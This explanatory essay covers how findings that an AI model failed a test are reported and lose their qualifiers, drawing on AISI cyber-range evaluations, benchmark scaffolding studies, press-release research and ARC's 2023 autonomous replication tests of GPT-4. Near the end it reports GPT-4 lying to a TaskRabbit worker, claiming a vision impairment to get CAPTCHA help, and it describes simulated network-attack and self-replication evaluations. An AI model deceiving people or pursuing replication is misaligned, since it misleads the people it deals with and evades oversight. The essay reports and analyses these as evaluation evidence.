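# How findings that an AI model cannot do something are reported and read

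## What a failed test of an AI model can and cannot show

Researchers test whether AI models can do tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer network, answering medical questions or reproducing the results of a scientific paper. Some tests concern dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication, in which an AI agent obtains resources, copies a model to other computers and keeps it running without human help. Others, called uplift trials, compare how well people do a task with and without AI. A negative capability result is a finding that a model, or people using it, failed at a task or did no better than a comparison group.

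Every such result holds under certain conditions, such as the model version, the date and the amount of computing the testers allowed. When stated, these conditions are called qualifiers. If writers leave them out when they turn a research paper into a press release, a headline or a policy document, "this model failed this test" becomes "AI cannot do this". Leaving out qualifiers is one cause of underclaiming, which means describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows. Overclaiming means describing them as more capable than the evidence shows.

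### One failed test

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, reported on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. The attack on it has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model could not complete the attack.

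AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The limit was 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. No defenders were active on the ranges, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It got stuck on sections of Cooling Tower made up of ordinary IT systems, so AISI cautioned that the failure does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model's performance was also still improving when it reached the token limit.

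Stated with its conditions, the finding is roughly "this version, with this prompt and budget, failed this task on this date". Someone who shortens it to "models cannot do it" drops the date and generalizes from one version to all models and from one simulated plant to all industrial systems. To conclude that "there is nothing to worry about", a reader must also assume that a model is harmless if it cannot finish the job alone, but a skilled attacker might help it past the step where it got stuck. That conclusion resembles the inability argument that a model is safe to release because it cannot cause a given harm.

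About a month later AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved state, of the same model, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The full statement of the April result is still true, but the shorter claim that "Mythos Preview cannot do it" was false by May. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of a dispute over the model's strength to specialists who relied on tests of the earlier, weaker version.

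### Performance, ability and elicitation

A test score records how a model performed on certain tasks in a certain set-up, and testers have to infer the underlying ability from it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from a construct, such as intelligence, which no test measures directly. They advise policymakers to ask what someone claims, what the test covered and whether the two match. Their main concern is claims that overstate what a model can do. A high score on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is evidence that a model can answer such questions, but only weak evidence that it has general reasoning ability. A low score on the same questions would be equally weak evidence that a model cannot reason.

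How much of a model's ability shows up in its score depends on elicitation, the work testers do to get its best performance, such as prompting it, giving it tools, allowing repeated attempts or training it further. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in several steps. In a simple scaffold, the model chooses an action, such as running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the output, and the model chooses again. More elaborate scaffolds add a planning stage or a second copy of the model that reviews progress.

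In late 2025, a change of scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench from 42% to 78%. CORE-Bench is a standard set of test tasks in which an agent receives the code and data of a published paper and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for comparing models under equal conditions, got the lower score when it ran the model in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. That was worse than the 51% of an older model, Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. The team checked this over three days and published the higher score in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

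Carlini had also found grading errors. The team regraded eight tasks on which the model's answers were valid, and removed one that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. These corrections brought the score to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved on its own page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The same model had gained 53 points, 36 from the scaffold and 17 from the corrections. Many of the grading errors penalised correct solutions that the team had not foreseen, so they had been much harder to notice when the best agents scored around 20%.

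Claude Code did not help every model. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with it than with CORE-Agent, and the team is unsure why. Results from other tests are also mixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on a set of general-assistant tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, beat METR's default scaffolds. One of the two models tested was Opus 4.5, whose CORE-Bench score had nearly doubled with Claude Code.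 The gain from a new scaffold presumably depends on the task and on how good the old scaffold was.

The computing budget has a similarly uneven effect, so a low budget is not always a fault in a test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than most published evaluations allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, scores rose by about 12 points when the budget increased from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, they rose by only 0.3 points, although the usual budget is just 16,000 tokens.

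Heavy elicitation can also give a model help that it would lack in ordinary use. In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues gave the model automatic feedback on whether each answer was right and let it try again, up to 999 times. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The larger gain is relevant to someone who can check answers automatically, such as a hacker who can see whether an attack worked, but it is a poor guide to what a student gets from asking once.

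Models sometimes fail test questions because they refuse to answer them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and that its standing dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures. A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards, and people who get around them may still be able to use the ability being tested.

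### Lower and upper bounds

For these reasons, testers often treat a score as a lower bound, because the model has shown this much ability and its true ability may be higher. "AI cannot do this" is a claim about an upper bound, a level of ability that the model does not exceed. A failed test supports that claim only if the testers have good grounds to think that better elicitation would not have helped.

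AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers a way to check whether the budget limited a model's score. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would have recorded only failures, however many times it repeated the test.

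A score that has stopped rising as the token budget grows is better evidence of a limit. All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget, so more tokens of the same kind would probably not have helped. McFadyen and colleagues still describe the flat curve as a property of their protocol, because a different scaffold might have produced larger gains.

### How much a failure should change an estimate

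One genuine success proves that a model has an ability, at least in the set-up of the test. A model does not complete a 32-step attack by luck, for example. Successes still need checking. The CORE-Bench team recalls that another benchmark, TauBench, counted empty responses as successful, and McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two separate runs. A capable model can also fail a test, so a failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

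Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability before the test that the model is capable, and let *m* be the miss rate, the probability that a capable model fails the test anyway. If an incapable model always fails, then after one failed test:

P(capable | failure) = (*p* × *m*) / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and a capable model would fail the test 60% of the time. The formula gives 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375. If 500 of 1,000 models are capable, 300 of those fail along with all 500 incapable ones, so 300 of the 800 failures come from capable models. A reader who began undecided should therefore still think there is a 37.5% chance that a model that failed is capable.

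If the test would miss a capable model only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model is capable from 0.5 to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09, which is strong evidence that it is not. If the test would miss a capable model every time, the probability stays at 0.5 and the failure provides no evidence. The Last Ones with a budget of 10 million tokens was a test of this second kind for the models AISI tried.

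The starting probability also matters. Someone who gives an ability a probability of 0.1 before testing, for example, would lower it to about 0.01 after a failure in the better of the two tests. A higher starting probability makes sense for a task only slightly harder than ones the model has already done, and the same failure should then leave more doubt about whether the model lacks the ability.

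Testers cannot observe the miss rate directly, but they can lower it by raising the budget until scores stop rising, trying several scaffolds, switching off safeguards, and reading the record of a run to see where the model got stuck. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra computing no longer lets a model complete new tasks.

### No successes in thirty attempts

A model that can do a task may also fail every attempt by chance. If it succeeds with probability *s* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that 30 attempts all fail is (1 − *s*)^30. This falls to 5% when *s* is 0.095, so at the usual 95% level of confidence, 0 successes in 30 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts, gives nearly the same answer. It is less accurate when there are few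 attempts. The exact upper limit is 26% after 10 failures and 45% after 5.

Such rates matter if an attacker loses little by failing and can try again. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. In Cooling Tower, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability, and ten attempts would have had about a 3% chance of missing it.

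The calculation applies only to the set-up that was tested. If a model fails 30 times with a poor scaffold, the tester knows that its success rate with that scaffold is low, but not what the rate would be with a better one.

### How findings expire

When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best score on the full set of questions was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model had tools for the later test, which may account for some of the rise. The 8% is still a correct record of early 2025, but anyone who cites it as a description of what AI can do today is wrong by a wide margin.

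Models solved a harder cyber range even sooner. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-secured network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on it. In December 2026, AISI reported that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the number of runs at 11 and 12 and quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". But AISI tested these two models with their cyber safeguards off, and a set-up error gave them extra starting access.

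A newer model may well still fail a test that an older one failed, and the only way to find out is to run the test again. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks.

### The qualifiers a reader needs

The table lists the conditions a reader needs to know to judge a finding that a model cannot do something, using the April 2026 failure on Cooling Tower as an example.

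| Qualifier | What to look for | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model and checkpoint, and whether its reasoning mode was on | The earlier of two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Date | When the test took place, which may be long before publication | Report of April 2026 |
| Task | What the model had to do, and where it failed | Simulated attack on an industrial control system; stuck on IT sections |
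| Elicitation effort | Prompts, scaffold and budget, and whether scores were still rising | 100 million tokens; range performance still rising |
| Tools and access | Software, internet or network access, safeguards on or off | Network access; no active defenders |
| Comparison group | Who or what the model, or its users, did no better than | None reported |
| Number of attempts | Runs per task, or participants in a trial | Not reported |

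In uplift trials, the comparison group matters most. A model that helps participants no more than internet search and expert help would may still help them more than textbooks alone, so a result of "no better than the comparison group" has to be read against what that group had. The number of participants also matters, as the number of attempts does when a model is tested alone, because a small trial can easily miss a real benefit.

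Research papers often omit even the simplest of these items. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers audited in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gave the date of the evaluation. Yet a result and most of its qualifiers can fit in one sentence. AISI, for example, estimates in a single sentence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, given AISI's own set-up, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in AISI's collection.

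## What analyses of papers, press releases and news show about lost qualifiers

Qualifiers on a test result can be lost in the paper's own abstract, in a later paper that cites it, in a press release, in a news story, or in a chatbot's summary. Researchers have counted the losses at several of these stages, but some of the best counts come from health research and have to be applied to AI with care.

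### Bowman's case studies

Samuel Bowman of New York University gave the first general account of underclaiming in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, and argued that researchers trying to counter hype about the field had often made false or misleading claims about the limits of its best systems.

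A qualifier can be lost when a paper cites an old failure as if it described current systems. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang used a simple algorithm to add text to examples from SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage. The additions fooled the best models of the time but not people. ReasoNet, the strongest model they studied, scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on that version, making about half as many errors. Later papers kept citing the 2017 result without mentioning which models it concerned. An award-winning paper from 2020 used it as evidence that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on unfamiliar kinds of examples.

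Bowman also measured how far research on models' weaknesses lagged behind the models. He drew a random sample of ten papers that analyzed language models from one track of NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which dates from fall 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. The sample was small, and when Bowman repeated this for a conference in late 2021, the median was two years.

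With a lag this long, someone who reviews the recent literature compares the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of older ones. On one test of common-sense reasoning, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied with much the same methods, scored 96%. Bowman suggests that reports of old failures persist because researchers deliberately repeat successes, but not failures, with each new generation of models.

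Researchers build some test sets by asking people to write questions while interacting with a model, then keeping only the questions it gets wrong. That model therefore scores zero on the set, and similar models also score badly, however able they are. A researcher could also build a set on which a careful human scores zero. People often disagree about the right answer to a question about language, so the researcher would only have to keep the questions on which that person disagreed with the majority. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of ability. Yet one paper relied on such a set to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences".

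His remaining case is a philosophical argument. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot in principle learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and things outside it. On that definition, though, a system could do well at text-only tasks such as translation without any access to meaning. Several later papers retold the argument as a finding about how models behave. One used it to motivate a new training technique, although a model trained that way would still have seen only text.

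Bowman argues that underclaiming does harm mainly because it makes researchers less credible. If a company sees that a language model screens job applications well for its purposes, and researchers then announce that such models understand nothing, the company has little reason to believe them. It will probably also ignore their next warning, that the model is biased against some applicants, even if that warning is correct. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems, because governments and companies are unlikely to act if researchers do not acknowledge that the technology is improving. Both arguments are plausible, but Bowman gives no example of an operator who dismissed a true warning for this reason.

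Apart from the ten-paper sample, Bowman's evidence consists of examples he selected. They show that underclaiming occurred in prominent papers, including one that won an award, but they don't show how common it was. He also proposed a three-part rule for reporting failures.

### Newer measurements of the lag

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, later measured the lag in a much larger sample of 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated general-purpose language models. For each, Gabashvili took the newest model that the publication named clearly enough to date and counted the days from its release to publication. The median was 474 days, or almost 16 months. It rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026.

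The 16-month lag is not comparable with the three years in Bowman's sample, because Bowman looked at papers that analyze how models work and fail, while Gabashvili looked at evaluations of all kinds, many of them medical. Developers also release models faster now. The share of publications that appeared after the developer had released a successor to the model rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026.

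Slow peer review is only part of the explanation. Among 545 journal articles with usable dates, the median model was already 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Most of the articles that a newer model had overtaken by publication had already been overtaken when they were submitted.

In medicine, the studies with the strongest designs test some of the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 PubMed records and found that the average lag grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. Randomized trials tested models with a median age of 21 months, compared with three months for preprints, and only half of the trials specified the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' lag to teams choosing older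 models. Of the trials that named a model, 62% used one from a family that its developer no longer updated. Among studies of families still being updated, trials lagged no further behind than other studies, though this group included only 22 trials.

A model's age in months is a rough guide to how far it trails the best models, because a new model can be weak. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to compare the best model in each paper with the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

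The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers do not give the date of testing. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap stayed positive under every assumption they tried.

They also found that many papers omit qualifiers before any journalist sees them. About 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI or language models in general, and the odds of such wording rose by 23% with each year of publication. Of the papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether the mode was on, and only 21.2% did so in the full text. Someone who reads only the abstract usually can't tell whether the model that failed was running at its full capability.

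These studies show that the literature describes older and weaker models than the ones people can use. None of them reran the tests, so they don't show how many of the literature's conclusions would change with a newer model.

### From paper to press release to news

The most detailed counts of what happens to findings after publication come from health research. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. Coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice that was more direct than the paper's, causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals or cells.

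The coders rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. A statement that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks low, one that it "might increase" the risk ranks higher, and one that it "increases" the risk ranks highest. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim ranked above the paper's. Two people coded about a quarter of the material independently and agreed 91% of the time.

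Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015, this time with two coders for every item. The table gives the 2011 result first and the replication second.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when the press release did not |
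|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% / 51% | 58% / 49% | 17% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% / 27% | 81% / 82% | 18% / 16% |
| Humans from animals or cells | 36% / 21% | 86% / 72% | 10% / 9% |

In both samples, news stories seldom exaggerated causal claims or findings from animal research unless the press release had already done so. For advice, the link disappeared in the replication, and Bratton and colleagues think this was because of how exaggerated advice was defined. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press office added a warning not to eat too much of it, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated advice.

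Neither study found that exaggerated university press releases got significantly more news coverage, although a Dutch study of 129 press releases found that exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to get some. Caveats were rare in the 2011 press releases, and news stories were more likely to include one if the press release did. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) studied press releases from journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* and, according to Bratton and colleagues, got broadly similar results. All these studies are observational, so they cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Other researchers have tested the effect of caveats experimentally.

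Qualifiers missing from a press release about an AI study are probably missing from the news too, since the same universities and newspapers are often involved. But many findings about AI models never pass through a university press office. AISI, for example, published the Cooling Tower result itself.

The rates of exaggeration carry over less well to reports of failed AI tests, because these reports lose their qualifiers in a way the coders did not count. The coders looked for error in one direction only, and their scale put a statement that two things are unrelated near the bottom. If a paper reported that it had found no effect and the press release announced that there was no effect, they would not have recorded an exaggeration.

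The method also uses the paper as its baseline. If an abstract already concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, a headline with the same wording counts as accurate. Since about half of AI abstracts use such general wording, a study of AI news using this method would miss many lost qualifiers. To catch them, it would have to compare each story with the test itself.

### Chatbot summaries of papers

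People increasingly read chatbot summaries of research, which can drop qualifiers too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. The originals were 100 abstracts from general science journals, 100 abstracts from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles.

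The coders marked a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things: described a whole category, such as "patients", without saying how many or which ones; stated a result in the present tense, as if it were true everywhere today; or recommended an action. They checked only whether the summary contained a broad conclusion when the original did not, and did not judge whether that conclusion was true.

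Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion. Given a plain request for a summary, ChatGPT-4o drew one in 65 of its summaries, LLaMA 3.3 70B in 89 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31. Narrowing was rare; ChatGPT-4o narrowed 3 conclusions and broadened 48. Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 80, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24.

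For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that specialists wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in the specialists'. Press officers and reporters might have done worse than the specialists, who write for other experts.

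In one published example of a negative result, the abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. The change of tense may do little harm here, because coffee's effect on the heart presumably stays the same from year to year. It matters more in findings about AI, because the next model release can make a present-tense claim of failure false.

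Peters and Chin-Yee did not specifically sample AI papers, so their rates may not apply there. Those rates depend heavily on how many qualifiers the original still contains. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already drew broad conclusions, which left the chatbots little to broaden. The researchers ran their tests in early 2024 and March 2025, so a reader who cites the results as a fact about chatbots in late 2026 would be making the mistake Bowman described.

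### Content analyses of AI news

The most direct way to measure underclaiming in the news would be a content analysis that codes both reported failures and reported successes and checks them against the evidence. Existing studies mostly code other things, such as themes, risks or tone. Most also cover countries in the Global North, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025).

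Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Roughly 8,900 were about AI, and the rest served as a comparison. They used two AI models to identify each article's tone and its moral, meaning the lesson the story conveys.

North American news stories about AI emphasized skepticism, risk and greed more than stories from other regions did, and progress and cooperation less. They had an estimated 33% chance of being negative in tone, compared with 13 to 15% in other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 41%. North American AI stories also carried a cautionary moral more often, by 15 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. Most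 of the extra caution therefore seems to reflect the generally negative tone of North American news.

These figures are not evidence of underclaiming, since a cautionary story may present AI either as too weak to trust or as dangerously strong. *VET* (Morris, 2026) offers a way to separate the two. The name stands for valence (whether the writer sees AI as good or bad), effectiveness (how well AI works) and trajectory (how fast it will improve and spread). Morris uses these to describe four common narratives in US media.

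| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

A count of tone groups doom and denial together because both are negative, although they differ on what AI can do. Underclaiming concerns effectiveness, which Piper and Pearman did not code. Morris did not count how often each narrative appears, and the examples are mostly books and essays by well-known people, with few news stories. The labels also carry a judgment, since "denial" implies that the view is wrong.

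*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) is more relevant to the question, because one of its categories is "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". That category's share of the coverage varied between countries. But the category is broad enough to include both a story about a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice and one about a model that failed an exam.

### The case that overclaiming is the larger problem

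Critics of AI hype think the problem is overclaiming rather than underclaiming. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who are among the best known, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that companies sell AI under false pretenses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a milder view. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to change the economy.

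Their case begins with incentives. AI companies need customers and investors, and Morris traces much of the hype to company heads and the venture capitalists who fund them. In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers are also under pressure, because overstating results gains them attention in a field flooded with papers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that is not limited to specific tasks.) No industry of similar size seems to profit when people believe AI is weak.

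People also seem inclined to believe in AI. Altmeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants did better at a task when they wrongly thought an AI system was helping them. This happened even when the researchers described the system negatively.

Altmeyer and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper that went viral on X. Its authors trained a simple statistical model to predict the coordinates of places from a language model's internal activity, and claimed that language models learn literal maps of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues fed noisy coordinates mixed with random data into a small, untrained neural network, and could still recover a rough map from its internal activity. If an untrained network contains a "map" in this sense, finding one in a language model is not evidence of human-like understanding. The viral paper's claims were later made more cautious.

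Past overclaiming also supports the critics. Bowman himself begins with a series of studies that overturned reported successes, and he cites a prominent 2018 paper that severely overstated its results by claiming that machine translation had reached human parity. He thinks hype is probably worst in company publicity and the media, where most people learn about AI.

The critics' last argument is that overestimating AI can hurt people who did not choose to use it. A company or government that believes an inflated claim may use a faulty system to screen job applicants, direct the police or decide who receives benefits, and the people affected often cannot challenge it. Someone who underestimates AI may only miss out on a useful tool. Morris objects that it seems contradictory to call AI ineffective and also warn that it will spread too quickly, but both can be true, since an employer who believes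 the hype can replace workers with a system that does the job worse.

The weakest part of this case is the claim that AI does not work. Morris cites evidence against it, including new solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, security flaws that human experts had missed, and a score of 87.6% on a standard programming test. Bowman's point about credibility also applies to critics whose main concern is present harm, since they will not persuade people who use a system every day that it is useless. And if an ability is dangerous, underestimating it can do far more harm than missing out on a useful tool. For example, an organization that believes AI models cannot attack its network has less reason to improve its defenses.

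Altmeyer and colleagues object to grand conclusions about general intelligence, while Bowman objects to outdated or unfounded conclusions about what models can do. These objections are compatible, since a reader can accept both that a map inside a language model does not show understanding and that a failure from 2017 does not describe the models of 2021. Bowman expects better evaluation and more careful writing to reduce both problems.

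### What the counts can decide

None of these studies counts overclaims and underclaims in the same sample of news by the same standard. Sumner and colleagues found many overclaims but did not look for underclaims. Bowman found underclaims because he was looking for them. Single cases, such as the coverage of Apple's 2025 paper on reasoning models, cannot show how common each kind of error is.

For research papers, Gringras and Salahshoor come closest to a fair comparison. They had expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to test models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did. Instead, the models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available, but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 points closer to the best available to 0.20 points further behind. Papers with negative conclusions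 do not appear to rest on especially weak models.

Papers that test old models tend to make AI look weaker than it is, except on the minority of tasks where newer models do worse. The failures they report may no longer hold, and even their successes understate what models can do now.

Leaving out that a result comes from a single model can either overstate or understate what AI can do. "AI can diagnose patients" is an overclaim if it is based on one success with one model, and "AI fails at diagnosis" is an underclaim if it is based on one failure. The 52.5% of abstracts that draw conclusions about AI in general include both positive and negative conclusions.

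The counts therefore give some reason to think that research papers, taken together, underrate current models on the tasks they test. They do not support the same conclusion about news or company publicity, where the motives to exaggerate are stronger and nobody has measured whether overstatement or understatement is more common. To measure this, researchers would have to sample news stories regardless of whether they report success or failure, find the test behind each, and record whether the story claims more or less than the test supports.

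Even that would show only how often each error occurs. The harm an error does depends on the decision it affects. An overclaim is the greater danger for a hospital choosing a diagnostic system, because patients will suffer if the system is worse than promised. But when a government is deciding whether to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks, an underclaim may do more harm, even if overclaims are far more common in the news.

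## Reports that models failed at autonomous replication, 2023 to 2026

Evaluators have tested autonomous replication repeatedly since 2023 and published the results in their own words each time. These tests can therefore show how a single finding changes as people retell it, which counts of many texts cannot.

### GPT-4 in March 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's testing team, led by Beth Barnes, later took the name ARC Evals and is now METR. The team put GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested whether the model, starting with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

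OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that the versions ARC tested were "ineffective at the autonomous replication task". OpenAI described the experiments as preliminary. ARC could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further for the task, and OpenAI warned that doing so might change the result. ARC also had only earlier versions, which could take in less text at once and were worse at solving problems than the released model. OpenAI acknowledged that these weaknesses had limited their performance. ARC would have to test the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make "a reliable judgement".

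A careful reader could see from this that the failure did not establish an upper bound on GPT-4's abilities. But OpenAI did not report the number of attempts or what help researchers gave the model during the tests.

In an example from the same pages, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI reports that the worker then provided the results.

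### How the TaskRabbit episode became the story

Most journalists led with GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* gave the finding that the model was "ineffective" at autonomous replication only near the end, though it mentioned that ARC had tested an earlier version without fine-tuning. The New York Post wrote in *ChatGPT update tricks human into helping it bypass CAPTCHA security test* (2023) that GPT-4 "had also mastered humanity's talent for deceit".

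Ars Technica covered the replication test under the headline "OpenAI checked to see whether GPT-4 could take over the world". The headline left the outcome open, but the article reported that ARC had not got the model to replicate. The Indian news site Firstpost ran a similar headline that described a belief instead of a check, "OpenAI believed GPT-4 could take over the world". According to Das, who wrote the Firstpost piece, the company had the model tested "to see how to stop it". Neither headline mentioned that the model had failed.

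The focus on the exchange with the worker is understandable, because it had a lie and a quotable line, while the main finding was that the model had not managed to do something. The exchange was also easy to use because it was the only one of ARC's tasks that OpenAI's system card described in detail. ARC Evals wrote months later that the excerpt had received "more attention than we anticipated".

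Some retellings also got details wrong, including articles by Futurism, PCMag and Mezha.Media, a Ukrainian technology site. A forum user reposted the text of the PCMag article as *The robot apocalypse is nigh*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, also lists the episode. The table compares their wording with what OpenAI and ARC reported.

| What OpenAI or ARC reported | The retelling | How it makes GPT-4 look |
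|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 was "ineffective at the autonomous replication task" | Mezha.Media: "ineffective in the task of autonomously repeating the conducted experiments" | Less capable |
| The model itself reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot | *The robot apocalypse is nigh*: it "was commanded to avoid revealing that it was a computer program" | Less deceptive |
| ARC saw the model fail at replication without fine-tuning, which might have improved it | Futurism: OpenAI conducted the deception test "without any additional task-specific fine-tuning" | More deceptive |
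| The researchers assigned the model the task of hiring a person | AI Incident Database: "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" | More willful |

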